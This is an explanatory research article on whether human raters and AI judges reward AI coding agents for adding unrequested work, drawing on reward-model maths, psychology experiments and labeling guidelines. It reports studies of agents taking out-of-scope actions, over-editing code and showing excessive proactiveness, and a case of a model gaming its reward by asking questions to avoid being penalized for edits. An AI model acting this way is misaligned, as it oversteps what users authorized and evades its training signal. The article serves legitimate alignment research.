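# Do human raters and AI judges reward AI agents for doing more than they were asked?

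## How judgments of agent work become training signals

An AI agent is a language model running inside a program that lets it take actions, such as reading files, running commands, editing code or searching the web, see the results, and continue to another step. Developers train and rank agents partly on judgments of quality. A person or another language model compares two outputs for the same request and picks the better one, and training shifts the agent toward the kind of output that gets picked. If judges tend to pick whichever output contains more, agents could learn to add things nobody asked for, such as extra features or files, or changes to working code.

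*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says that evaluating an agent means evaluating both the model and the harness, the program around it. The guide distinguishes a run's trajectory, the full record of its messages, tool calls and results, from its outcome, the state the agent leaves behind. If an agent reports that it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

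For example, a user says that an export function writes the wrong date and asks an agent to fix it. Output A fixes the bug by changing one line. Output B makes the same fix, but also adds input validation (code that rejects malformed dates) and a new test file, and edits the README (the document that introduces the project).

Automatic tests can't choose between two outputs, A and B, that both pass. Much of the training of coding agents is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task several times, each attempt earns a reward, and an update makes the better-rewarded behaviour more likely. When tests are the only source of reward, a passing attempt earns 1 and a failing one earns 0. As Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, common methods compare each attempt's reward with the others in its group, so when every attempt passes, the update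 can't favour any of them. Training can then favour B over A within that group only if it uses another signal. One candidate is a preference judgment, in which a human rater or AI judge picks the better of two outputs for the same request.

### From a choice to a score

The method for turning judgments into training signals comes from work on chatbots. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers converse with a language model that offered two responses at each turn. The workers picked the more helpful and honest response and could mark how strongly they preferred it. The team discarded the comparisons with the weakest preferences and counted the rest equally, so the remaining data recorded only which response each worker preferred. Data like these don't show whether a rater picked Output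 B because the tests looked useful or because it looked like more work.

A reward model turns those records into numbers. Developers train it on preference judgments to give any output a score, and the agent's own training then tries to maximize that score. The bridge between choices and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. If rA and rB are the two scores, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

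Equal scores give each output a 50% chance of being preferred. If 60% of raters choose Output B over Output A, the matching score gap is the natural logarithm of the odds, rB − rA = ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A gap of 2 would correspond to an 88% preference.

Training finds such gaps by adjusting the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For this one pair, that means minimizing −0.6 ln p − 0.4 ln(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance that B wins. The minimum is at p = 0.6. In practice, usually only one or a few raters judge each pair, so the model has to learn from thousands of different pairs what the winners had in common.

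Only the gap between the two scores is meaningful, because adding 10 to both leaves every predicted choice the same. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, accordingly describes a reward model as "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device". A gap of 0.41 is modest, but training can magnify it by pushing the agent toward the higher score, however small the gap.

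The method is still routinely used. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) fitted the formula to human choices, starting from a 72-billion-parameter language model. *CodeScaler* (2026) applies it to pairs of preferred and rejected code solutions, then uses the scores in reinforcement learning. Leaderboards use similar arithmetic. An arena is a public platform where users compare the outputs of two unnamed models and vote for one. The votes produce a ranking, often on a scale like the Elo ratings of chess. Bai and colleagues equate one unit of their model's score with about 174 Elo points, so the 60% preference for Output B would correspond to roughly 70 points.

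The rater can also be an LLM judge, which is a language model prompted to score or compare outputs. Wu and colleagues turned such a judge's comparisons into rewards for an agent. Their agent makes several attempts at a task, and tests sort the attempts into passes and failures. The same model then acts as judge, comparing attempts within each group two at a time and returning a winner with a label for how clear the win was. A Bradley–Terry fit turns the comparisons into scores, which are added to the test result as a small bonus or penalty, capped so that a failing attempt can never receive a higher reward than a passing one.

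For passing attempts, the judge's instructions favour a targeted fix without brittle or unnecessary changes, which would count for Output A. That instruction did not affect the headline results, because the main experiments applied the adjustment only to failed attempts. In those experiments, a 14-billion-parameter model went from solving 32.1% to 34.7% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 Python tasks drawn from real projects.

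### What "more" can mean

Output B does more than Output A, but users may feel very differently about different kinds of additional work. Much depends on whether the work is within scope, which is what the user's request authorizes, including any change the task requires.

Thoroughness is more complete or more carefully checked work within that scope. For example, the agent behind Output A might have run the export for a leap day and for a user in another time zone before settling on its one-line change. The patch would look the same without those checks, so a rater who saw only the patch could not reward them.

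Initiative is anything an agent does beyond the request. Sometimes it is only a suggestion. For example, an agent asked to fix a line of code might fix it, mention that the function also accepts malformed dates, and ask whether the user wants a check. The user can decline after reading one sentence. If the agent writes the check without asking, it has made an out-of-scope addition (an unrequested change, feature, file or action that the agent carried out), which the user then has to review and perhaps undo.

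*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave, makes the same distinction. Claude should point out other bugs it notices while fixing the one it was asked about, "but not necessarily fix" them. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* gives developers whose agents overbuild a blunter sample instruction. It permits only changes that are "directly requested or clearly necessary", adds that a bug fix needs no cleanup of the surrounding code, and restricts needless validation and documentation. An agent that followed it would produce something close to Output A. But the same guide supplies one prompt that makes Claude implement changes by default and another that makes it hold back until the user clearly asks, so whether an agent suggests changes or makes them depends partly on the prompt.

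Overeagerness is an agent's tendency to take actions the user didn't authorize while pursuing the user's goal. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, stress that the agent is still pursuing the user's goal, because this separates overeagerness from sabotage, where the agent works toward some other end. Over-editing is narrower and means changing more code than a correct fix needs. Either can happen without the other. An agent that rewrites the whole export function to repair one line has over-edited, but it hasn't necessarily gone beyond what the user authorized. Deleting an old backup file along the way would be overeager, even though it involves no code edits.

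### Where a request ends

Some changes that nobody mentioned are part of the job. If the corrected line calls a date library that the file doesn't yet load, the agent has to add the line that loads it. If another function relied on the wrong date format, that function has to change too. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines an action as out of scope only if the prompt authorized it neither explicitly nor implicitly. Users rarely list what is off limits, so the agent has to infer what is implicitly authorized. In one test case, the user casually asks the agent to tidy a folder. The folder holds some junk files and the only copy of a set of production passwords, which is in a file whose name makes it look old.

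For code there is a direct way to test necessity. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, took 6,728 agent patches that had solved SWE-bench Verified tasks, undid each block of changes on its own, and reran the tests. If the tests still passed, the block counted as unneeded. The median model had changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developer, which looks like over-editing on a grand scale. Yet 61% of the extra edits were tests and 13% were documentation, and on average 89% of the code blocks in an agent's patch were necessary. (On a second benchmark, made of longer feature-building tasks, 58% of the extra edits were code.)

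Even this procedure doesn't clearly separate needed code from unneeded code. Judged by the task tests alone, a third of the human developers' code blocks were unneeded. A stricter check also counted a block as needed if it changed the program's behaviour in the same way as the developer's patch. The developers' share of unneeded blocks then fell to 3%, unsurprisingly, since the check used their own patch as the standard. The agents' share went from slightly lower than the developers' to slightly higher.

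Whether Output B's test file goes beyond the request depends on the project. Many projects won't accept a bug fix without a test, so there the test is part of the request even if the user didn't mention it. In a throwaway script, it's clutter. Askell and colleagues call such unstated standards "background desiderata". Lim and Neo had their AI judge flag its "tough calls", the verdicts where an action was close to the limit of what the user had authorized.

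So a rater who prefers Output B may be right. Goel and colleagues planted small artificial bugs in the patched code to check whether the tests agents added were useful. Those tests caught 68% of the bugs, compared with 46% for the existing tests in the same files. They also caught 23% of the bugs that the benchmark's own tests had missed.

The case for the added validation is weaker. Among the unneeded code blocks that Goel and colleagues probed, 89% changed what the program did, for instance by raising an error on nearby inputs. If Output B now rejects dates that the export used to accept, some exports that used to work will fail. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) had agents carry out follow-up tasks on code written by either a human or an agent. In 12 of 16 comparisons, the agents solved fewer tasks when they built on agent code, by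 as much as 13.1 percentage points. Subtle differences in input validation and error handling were among the clearest predictors of those failures. That is a correlation, and it concerns code the task had called for, so it doesn't show that Output B's validation is harmful, but it is a reason to doubt that extra validation is harmless.

So a preference for fuller work is a bias only when the extra content isn't worth the burden it puts on the user. The clearest example is length bias, the tendency to score longer outputs higher than shorter ones of equal quality. To detect such a bias, researchers use a counterfactual pair, two outputs that differ, as far as possible, in only one feature. Outputs A and B are a poor counterfactual pair because they differ in validation, tests and documentation, so a preference for B could be due to any of these.

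### From raters to agents

Preference judgments can teach agents to do more than users ask only if three things happen. Human or AI raters must prefer outputs that do more than was asked. Reward models trained on those preferences must learn to score added content higher. Agents trained on those scores must then do more than they are asked.

A reward model may not learn a preference that raters hold. Perhaps few of the pairs in the training data differ the way A and B do, or perhaps the fuller output was usually also the correct one, and the model ties its score to correctness. The labels are also noisy. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. A reward model can also overvalue content that careful raters would mark down. Bai and colleagues' models scored a detailed but subtly wrong account of US presidential elections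 much higher than a plain admission of ignorance, although the admission was the intended answer. (This was an unusual test, because people had written both responses and the models had trained only on machine-written text.) *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends checking a reward model on choices it hasn't seen, on its calibration, and on the behaviour that results from training with it.

A high score for added work does not guarantee that training will produce an agent that adds more. The score is often only one part of the reward, and agents can earn reward in ways nobody planned. Bai and colleagues found that their scores were good predictors of human choices within the range they had checked, but became unreliable when training pushed them much higher.

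At Cursor, the company behind a popular coding tool, user feedback was teaching an agent to do less rather than more. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that Cursor trains its Composer model on signals from real users, and that part of the reward came from the edits the model made. Composer could not be penalized for code it didn't write, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. The rate of editing would have dropped steeply if the team had not noticed and changed the reward.

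It is just as risky to infer from an agent's overeager behavior that its raters were biased. Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, has reported "excessive proactiveness" in Kimi K3. According to Lim and Neo, Moonshot suspects the cause is training on long tasks, which an agent can finish only by pushing past obstacles. Such training could produce the behavior even if no rater favored extra work. The product an agent runs in also affects how often it oversteps, even when the model's training is the same. Qu and colleagues ran the same Claude model in several agent products, and the share of runs with an out-of-scope action was 1.1% in a product that stops to ask before continuing and 27.7% in one that doesn't.

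## Psychology experiments on visible effort and perceived quality

Raters may prefer Output B, the date fix with extra validation, tests and documentation, partly because it looks like more work. Psychologists call this the effort heuristic. When people find quality hard to assess, they treat apparent effort as a sign of it. The experiments on this are mostly about art and online services, and most predate AI agents.

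### Poems, paintings and armour

In *The Effort Heuristic*, Kruger, Wirtz and colleagues (2004) report three experiments in which participants judged the same object but were given different accounts of how it was made. In the first, participants read a poem and were told that the poet had spent either 4 or 18 hours on it. They rated how much they liked the poem and how good it was, then estimated what a poetry magazine would pay for it. The 18-hour group rated the poem higher and estimated a higher price.

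The second experiment used two paintings by the same artist, *12 Lines* and *Big Abstract*. Half the participants believed that the first had taken 4 hours and the second 26, and the other half believed the reverse. They rated each painting and then compared the two directly, so this design is the closest of the three to a preference judgment. Participants preferred *12 Lines* when they thought it had taken longer, and tended to prefer *Big Abstract* when they thought the reverse. Self-described art experts relied on the hours about as much as novices did.

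In the third experiment, participants rated pictures of medieval arms and armour. Half believed that the blacksmith had spent 110 hours on the last piece, and half believed 15. Some saw a sharp image and others a low-resolution one. Participants again gave higher ratings when they believed the piece had taken longer, and the difference was larger for the low-resolution image, which made quality harder to judge. If the same holds for agents, apparent effort should affect ratings most when a rater can't easily check the work, as with a long patch to an unfamiliar project.

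These results have only partly replicated. Ziano, Yeung and colleagues (2023), in *"The Effort Heuristic" Revisited*, reproduced the painting result with online participants but not the poem result. They revised the poem experiment, ran it again on another recruitment platform, and got mixed results. They did not repeat the armour experiment, which tested the claim that matters most for agents, that effort counts for more when quality is hard to see.

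What people infer about quality from effort also depends on their beliefs about the kind of work. Cho and Schwarz (2008), in *Of great art and untalented artists*, exposed some participants to the idea that good art takes effort and others to the idea that it takes talent. Participants drew different conclusions from the artist's effort depending on which idea they had seen. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in *The effort heuristic in little-c evaluations*, used twenty drawings from a test of everyday creativity and report an "effort-derogation effect", in which effort counted against the work. Many programmers believe that a good bug fix is a small one, and a rater who shares that belief could plausibly count Output B's size against it.

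People also overrate work they put effort into themselves. In an experiment in *Work More, Then Feel More*, participants who put more effort into writing an advertising slogan rated their own slogan at 4.84 on average, against 3.95 for those who put in less. Outside judges saw no difference between the two sets. So a user who has spent an hour steering an agent may judge its output less neutrally than someone who sees only the result.

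### The labor illusion

Many agents show their steps as they work, listing the files they open, the commands they run and the pages they search. Buell and Norton (2011), in *The Labor Illusion*, studied an earlier, simpler version of this kind of display. They had 266 people search for the same trip on a simulated travel website that always returned the same flights and prices. Some participants got the results at once. The rest waited between 10 and 60 seconds, watching either a plain progress bar or the same bar with a changing list of the sites being searched and the fares found so far.

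On a seven-point scale of perceived value, participants rated the site 5.36 with the list and 4.96 without it, a gap of nearly half a standard deviation. Scores fell gradually as the wait grew, but the list raised them at every length of wait. Participants who watched the search valued the site at least about as highly as those who got instant results.

In a second experiment, 118 people used two rival sites that showed identical flights, one instantly and one slowly, and said which they would choose. When the slow site displayed its search, 62% chose it after a 30-second wait and 63% after a 60-second wait. When it showed only a progress bar, 42% and 23% did. On the Bradley–Terry scale used for reward models, displaying the search instead of only a progress bar moved the 60-second site from 1.21 below its instant rival to 0.53 above it. This change of about 1.7 is roughly four times the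 gap that corresponds to a 60% preference.

The list told people which sites had been searched, so part of its appeal could have been that information. Buell and Norton tested that explanation, along with credibility and uncertainty, and concluded that the effect comes from perceived effort and reciprocity: people felt that the service had worked for them and valued it more in return. Buell, Kim and Tsay (2015), in *Creating Reciprocal Value Through Operational Transparency*, found a similar effect with human workers. Customers who could watch the process perceived more effort and valued the service more.

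Without the display, most people preferred the instant site, so they valued the visible work rather than the delay. Buell and Norton say the effect also depends on the quality of the outcome. Everyone in the two travel experiments received the same usable list of flights, so those experiments didn't test whether visible effort makes up for a bad result.

### Waiting for a language model

A delay alone seems to be enough to make people rate a chatbot's replies more highly. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) had 240 people use GPT-4o for three tasks, either creating something, such as a slogan, or getting advice. The software held back each reply for 2, 9 or 20 seconds, depending on the group, and then displayed the text at the same speed for everyone. The 2-second group rated the replies as less thoughtful and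 less useful than the slower groups did.

Participants often took the delay as a sign that the AI was deliberating, although the long waits made some of them frustrated or doubtful about its reliability. The model wrote its replies live, so different people read different texts. But the same model wrote all the replies and participants were assigned to groups at random, so it is unlikely that the slower groups got better answers.

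A bare delay may have raised ratings here but lowered them on the travel site because the two studies asked about different things, the quality of an answer and the value of a service. AI companies also offer slower modes that reason for longer and are supposed to be more accurate, so people may take a chatbot's pause as a sign of better reasoning, which they would not infer from a progress bar. Tan and colleagues found that the delay had no effect on how often participants sent prompts, edited them or copied text.

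An agent that adds validation and tests will usually run for longer than one that changes a single line. If raters watch the run, they might favor Output B because it took longer, before they read any code. But agents can work for minutes or hours, and an experiment that stops at 20 seconds can't show when raters would lose patience.

### The same text with a different label

Other experiments vary who appears to have made the work. In the main experiment of *The Effects of Perceived AI Use On Content Perceptions* (2024), 1,641 participants read short news items, travel descriptions, health articles or jokes. Humans wrote all the texts, and the researchers matched the versions for length and level of detail. Each participant saw three versions, one credited to a named person, one to a person "with AI assistance", and one labelled AI-generated.

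The labels had small effects. On five-point scales, average satisfaction was 3.36 for the human label and 3.27 for the AI label. Perceived effort was 3.24 for the human label and 3.12 for the AI label, but the overall effect of the labels on effort fell just short of significance. Ratings of originality, presentation and trustworthiness did not differ reliably. When participants saw all three versions together and had to choose, the label made no significant difference, and almost nobody gave it as a reason. A belief can therefore shift ratings of single items slightly without changing preference judgments.

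The reason people did give is more relevant to padded agent work. Most participants in the news group said they had chosen the article with the most detail, but they disagreed about which article that was. Raters evidently look for detail, or at least cite it when they explain a choice. Their explanations are poor evidence that one text actually had more detail.

Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, tested whether such ratings match how much money and time people will give up to read a story. Their 654 participants read the first part of a short story that GPT-4 wrote in the style of the author Jason Brown. Half were led to believe that Brown had written it, and half were told that ChatGPT had. Before rating the story, participants stated how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up, and how many minutes of transcription they would do, to read the ending. A randomly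 drawn price then decided whether they paid, which gave them a reason to answer honestly.

The AI label lowered an index of quality ratings by 0.28 standard deviations. It did not significantly change the average payment (0.2 cents lower), the work people offered, or the time they spent reading. Even the 37% who said they would pay more for human writing did not do so, although those of them who saw the AI label rated the story half a standard deviation lower.

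This experiment did not measure perceived effort, and the bias it found is against AI, so it can't explain a preference for Output B. If both outputs come from agents, they also have the same label. The experiment is relevant to ratings in general because people's opinions can differ from what they choose when they have to live with the consequences. A paid rater who picks Output B never has to review the added validation again or maintain it, while a user does.

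### The "good-effort bonus" for failed coding tasks

Credit for effort also appears in an evaluation of coding agents, even in cases where the agent failed. In *ToM-SWE*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) paired a coding agent with a second agent that records the user's habits and preferences and advises the first. They tested it on 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, rewritten as vague requests, and collected satisfaction scores from 1 to 5. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the coding model, the paired system failed the task but still received a high satisfaction score (3.5 or more) in 21.5% of cases, compared with 8.8% for the ordinary agent. Two other models showed the same pattern. Zhou and colleagues suggest that users give a "good-effort bonus" for a sound process even without a working fix.

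However, the users were simulated by GPT-5, which played developers with set profiles, read the full session and gave the scores. The researchers reviewed 30 scores by hand and found a correlation of 0.86 with human evaluation. This supports the scoring overall but is little evidence about failed tasks in particular. The scoring instructions also covered communication and problem-solving approach, so the scores were partly designed to credit process. Seventeen professional developers used the system for three weeks, but they accepted or rejected its suggestions and did not rate failed tasks.

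The bonus is therefore weak evidence about people. It is better evidence about LLM judges, because a simulated user who scores a session is an LLM judge. Developers can also use such scores to train agents. Even for these judges, success mattered most. For the paired system with Claude Sonnet 4, whether the task was solved accounted for 55% of the variation in satisfaction.

Zhou and colleagues read 44 of the sessions that failed but were rated well. They found that 61% earned their scores through systematic, well-targeted investigation and 39% through clear communication and visible progress, so the bonus did not go to whichever agent did the most. One simulated user praised a "precise fix with minimal back-and-forth". This user was crediting careful work within the request, and Output A could have earned the same credit.

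### Beliefs about effort and delivered work

Most of these experiments change what people believe about how something was made without changing the thing itself. They therefore provide good counterfactual pairs for perceived effort, unlike Outputs A and B. The experiments make it credible that apparent effort contributes to a preference for B, but they don't show how much.

It also leaves open what an agent would learn from raters who reward apparent effort. An agent could look hardworking by adding unrequested features, or by changing one line and describing at length the leap-day and time-zone checks it did first. If raters see the trajectory, the second approach might get the same credit without any out-of-scope additions, even if the checks were poor. If raters see only the final patch, added code and files are among the few signs of effort they can see.

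An experiment on agents could separate the effect of apparent effort from that of added content by showing raters the small patch or the large one, each with either a short log or a long one. If raters preferred the long log when the patch was the same, they would be using the effort heuristic. Preferring the large patch when the log was the same would show that the added content itself attracts them, though researchers would still have to find out whether raters valued its usefulness or its size.

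## What labelers and models are told that helpfulness means

Raters who are impressed by visible effort might still choose the smaller fix if instructed to. Companies that pay people to compare outputs usually give them written guidelines, and some also publish documents on how their models should behave. Under most of the public texts, a helpful response should do everything the user requested and avoid doing more, though some leave the matter largely to the rater's taste.

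### Early instructions for chatbots

In 2022 OpenAI introduced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT trained partly on contractors' rankings of model outputs. For the final evaluation, OpenAI told these labelers that a helpful output follows the user's intention and helps solve the task. It should answer the question the user meant to ask, even if the user phrased it badly, and it should not ramble. OpenAI also came close to a rule against out-of-scope additions by telling labelers that an output should not assume context the user never gave. For example, if a user wants a polite reply to an email, the model shouldn't make up an excuse for missing an event.

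OpenAI revised its instructions to labelers as the project went on. While they were producing training data, it told them to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness. For the evaluation, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first.

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic gave their crowdworkers more freedom, mostly letting them decide for themselves what "helpful" meant. They hoped that a variety of judgments would be as useful as a smaller, carefully checked dataset. Workers who wanted more guidance could read a page of advanced instructions. According to that page, when given a practical request, the AI should realize that "you just want a concise response" and should not fill time with "irrelevant chatter". In a later message, the team suggested that workers ask the model for either a very concise or a very thorough answer, and reward it for following the instruction.

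One of Anthropic's worked examples favours a fuller answer. A user asks the price of a flight from Dallas to Atlanta, which the model can't look up. The instructions rate simply admitting this as good, but less helpful than also recommending a search engine and guessing at a few hundred dollars. The guess is useful and within the request, so the example rewards thoroughness. But the recommended reply bases its guess on a distance of roughly two thousand miles, when the cities are a little over 700 miles apart, an error the example's writer apparently missed.

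Some instructions barely define helpfulness. In *Comparison Labeling Instructions*, Lambert (2023) told raters that helpful means "whatever answer you personally find more useful". Lambert also asked for "complete responses", but only meant that the text should not break off mid-word or mid-sentence. Lambert based the instructions partly on OpenAI's public guidelines for InstructGPT, but did not include their warning about long answers.

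### Separate scales for helpfulness and verbosity

Raters can also score the amount of content separately from helpfulness. For *HelpSteer*, a dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) had about 200 people in the United States rate 37,120 responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They hoped to stop models from learning to treat longer answers as better.

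On these scales, an answer that leaves out part of the request loses points for correctness, because a correct response "covers everything required in the instruction". Extra content affects the verbosity score, where the lowest rating is for a response with nothing "outside of what is requested by the prompt". This low rating describes the response and does not penalize it. Under the guidelines, a response can be verbose because it repeats itself or because it offers "rich and insightful detail".

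The helpfulness ratings correlated strongly with correctness (0.85) and only weakly with verbosity (0.26) and complexity (0.24). These raters evidently did not treat the longest answer as the most helpful. The weak correlation with verbosity could mean that raters somewhat preferred longer answers, or that longer answers contained more of what the user needed.

Keeping the scales separate doesn't guarantee a concise model, because developers still have to choose what to request. Wang and colleagues used the ratings to train a model that takes a requested level for each quality. When they generated answers for their tests, by default they set all five scales to the maximum, including verbosity.

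### A coding guideline applied to the two outputs

Two years later, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) included guidelines that cover code. Raters with software engineering experience compared pairs of responses, and the dataset includes 8,857 coding comparisons. Each rater scored both responses on five scales much like the earlier ones, then stated which was better and by how much. Raters were supposed to base that choice on the overall helpfulness score.

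For the export function, these guidelines favour the smaller change. Suppose the user pastes the code into a chat and gets back either Output A, the one-line fix, or Output B, the same fix plus input validation, tests and an edited README. Both repair the date, so both should score well for correctness. The top helpfulness score is for a response that is "to the point without any unnecessary information", so only Output A can earn it if the rater considers the additions unnecessary. Verbosity normally has no direct effect on the ranking, but raters should mark down irrelevant details under clarity. If the two responses still seem equal, the rater should slightly prefer the shorter one, Output A.

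A rater could still follow the guidelines and reach the opposite verdict. Under the guidelines, raters favour "relevant additional explanations" and consider whether code has enough comments (notes in the code that explain it). Output B may look better on both counts. A rater who thinks any proper bug fix includes a test could also mark Output A as incomplete.

Lambert's instructions would lead to a less predictable result. They list two reasons a response may be unhelpful: the model only promises to do the task, or it writes out an imaginary conversation with the user. Neither applies to A or B, so the rater has to rely on personal preference, and a paid rater won't have to maintain B's extra files. The instructions don't favour B, but they wouldn't correct a rater who picked it because it looked like more work.

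Neither document was written for agents. Wang and colleagues told their raters to skip any task that required the model to work with files or software on a computer, which rules out the export task as an agent would normally receive it. They note that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring specialists to label data, but most of the guidelines that leading laboratories now use are unpublished. Those guidelines may or may not contain detailed rules about unrequested changes.

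### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

The laboratories have published more about how the models should behave. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* recommends "controlling side effects" and "staying within bounds" to limit the harm from a model's mistakes. It also recommends giving users the information they need to make their own decisions. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that when an agent's instructions leave something out, the agent should fill in the details itself "while carefully controlling real-world side effects".

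Suppose the user says only that the date is wrong, and the rest of the project writes dates with the year first. Choosing that format fills in a missing detail, and an agent that stopped to ask about it would be tiresome. But nothing in the request requires the validation in Output B, which could break exports that used to work. The README edit is also unrequested, but it doesn't change how the program runs. OpenAI's principle therefore counts more heavily against the validation than against the README edit, and on the whole it favours Output A.

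Anthropic's constitution for Claude says Claude should point out other bugs without necessarily fixing them. The best response would again be similar: Output A with a sentence about malformed dates. An unofficial *Glossary* of the constitution defines autonomy as respect for people's right to make informed decisions about matters within their purview. A suggestion leaves the decision about validation with the user. The constitution also tells Claude to meet standards the user hasn't stated, which could count in favour of Output B's test file if the project requires one.

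All these texts allow clarifying questions. OpenAI told its InstructGPT labelers to reward a request for clarification when an instruction was too confusing, and Wang and colleagues reminded raters that a clarifying question is sometimes the best response. In its early instructions, Anthropic also warned about needless questions. In one example, a user asks how to introduce a new dog to the family cat, and the model replies by asking for a description of the pets. Anthropic treats this as evasive because the model doesn't need the description to begin helping.

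Askell and colleagues say the constitution plays a crucial role in Claude's training, and they aim to keep all of Anthropic's other guidance consistent with it. If they have succeeded, Anthropic's current instructions to raters should also discourage unrequested fixes. But the constitution states their intentions, and they acknowledge that Claude's behaviour may not always match it.

### Whether raters follow the instructions

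Clear instructions do not always change what raters choose. Anthropic told its crowdworkers to be very suspicious of any web link, because the model had no internet access and often invented addresses. According to Bai and colleagues, the workers still often preferred responses with links that didn't work. A link makes an answer look better researched, and checking it takes a few seconds, much less time than checking whether forty lines of validation code are needed.

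Raters also disagree about when a response says too much. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), they agreed less about verbosity than about helpfulness on every version of the calculation. During the rating, the NVIDIA team had to clarify how to judge helpfulness when the user's instructions were unclear. That is also when it is hardest to tell what an agent has permission to do.

Evidence that guidance works comes mainly from the reasons raters give. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) used a language model to sort raters' written explanations for their choices. About 90% mentioned qualities close to those on the rating scales, while 5.9% mentioned style and 1.4% mentioned factors such as agreement with the user. The NVIDIA team took this as a sign that its guidance kept raters focused on substance. But raters who know which reasons their employer wants may give those reasons even when something else drove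 their choice. In the 2025 dataset, 38% of the explanations for coding choices contained a word about length or detail. The word list included both "concise" and "comprehensive", so the figure shows that coding raters paid attention to the amount of content, but it doesn't show whether they preferred more or less.

A trained model can drift far from the written standard, as an example from the same dataset shows. Wang and colleagues asked a language model for a folk tune in ABC notation, which represents music as text. The original model gave a tune and a short explanation. After training with a reward model built from the general, science and coding ratings, it added an introduction to the notation, a line-by-line commentary, a list of software and five tips for composers. When the reward model was built from the multilingual ratings instead, the answer stayed short. Both groups of raters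 had the same core guidelines, including the same top score for an answer free of unnecessary information, so their wording can't account for the difference. This is only one prompt, so it doesn't show how common the change was.

### Stated priorities and actual ratings

Labelers' own values could also be a poor guide to what they reward. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, tested this with PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Its 1,396 participants first rated how important they considered it for an AI's responses to be factual, helpful, creative, safe and so on. They then held a median of six conversations each. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100, which produced 29,347 rated responses from 21 models.

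Chen and colleagues compared answers to the same message, adjusting for the model that wrote them and for several other features. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others scored 5.56 points higher, the largest effect of any feature they measured. Lists and headings added 1.93 points per standard deviation. The opening survey had not included questions about length or formatting.

Longer answers may also have been better, so this is not a clean measure of length bias. The median response was only 57 words, and a length cap cut off about 13% of responses mid-sentence, so many of the shorter answers may have been too short. When participants later compared two answers from the same model, the advantage of length fell to 1.84 points. These results don't show that people would prefer a 500-line patch to a 50-line one.

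If people reward what they say they value, a participant who says factual answers matter most should give a larger bonus for factual content. Chen and colleagues tested this with a text measure for each of seven qualities. On average, the bonus grew by 0.09 points for each standard deviation of stated importance, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. But the text measures were crude; the one for factual content counted numbers and capitalized words. When the team instead used other participants' opinions of how factual, creative or safe each model was, the figure rose to 0.93. People's stated priorities partly matched their ratings, but revealed almost nothing about the reward for length.

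Specific requests were more informative. Chen and colleagues used rules to search participants' written comments for complaints about length. At least 24% of participants asked for a longer or more detailed answer at some point, and 7% asked for a shorter one. These shares are rough, because a human check suggested that the rules missed about four in five requests of either kind and that roughly a quarter of those they flagged were mistaken. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations rewarded length less. An increase of one standard deviation in such requests went with a 0.78-point smaller bonus for length, so most of these participants still rewarded longer answers. The link also held when the team counted only requests from earlier conversations.

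The researchers learned little about length from participants' explanations for individual choices. The reasons closely matched participants' own judgments of the chosen answer, such as how factual it seemed, and were only weakly related to features of the text. Longer answers also tended to seem more factual and informative, so someone can sincerely report choosing an answer because it was informative when its length helped create that impression. This weakens the reassurance NVIDIA drew from its raters' explanations.

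PRISM contains chatbot conversations on open topics, values and controversies, so the size of these effects may not carry over to code, though the difference between abstract priorities and specific requests is more likely to. A laboratory that tells raters to reward helpfulness and then reads their reasons could miss a preference for unrequested files. Chen and colleagues recommend measuring concrete features directly, which for agents would mean counting the added files and changed lines in the outputs that raters choose. Their results also give some reason to think that a laboratory would learn more from a specific question, such as whether the agent changed anything the user hadn't asked for, than from a general question about quality.

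## What users vote for when they compare finished agent work

An arena for agents can do the counting that Chen and colleagues recommend, because it keeps the logs and files behind every vote. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did this for data analysis. A user uploads a dataset, writes a request and picks one model. The platform adds a second model, runs both on the task, and shows the two finished analyses in random order without the models' names. The user reviews the reports, code and other files and votes for one analysis. Over four months, 779 users cast 2,038 votes on the work of 12 models.

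The analyses took an average of 12 minutes to run, and the average PDF report had 13 pages and about 3,200 words. A user would need roughly half an hour to read two reports without checking any of the statistics.

### The reasons users gave

Users could tick one or more reasons for their choice, and did so for 1,751 votes. "More complete" was the most common, at 60.9%, ahead of "More accurate" at 48.5% and "Better charts" at 31.8%. "Faster" came last among the named reasons, at 11.1%. The list had no option for a shorter report or one closer to the request. Users who liked an analysis because it was brief had to pick another reason or comment under "Other", so the tally doesn't measure how many users wanted less.

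A more complete analysis doesn't necessarily go beyond the request. In a task about health expenditure, the winner got credit for adding to a pooled regression (a single model fitted to all the countries together) separate models for individual countries, nonlinear relationships and a comparison of the models' errors. These additions went beyond the request if the user had asked only for a pooled regression, but they were part of a thorough answer if the user had asked an open question, such as what drives health spending.

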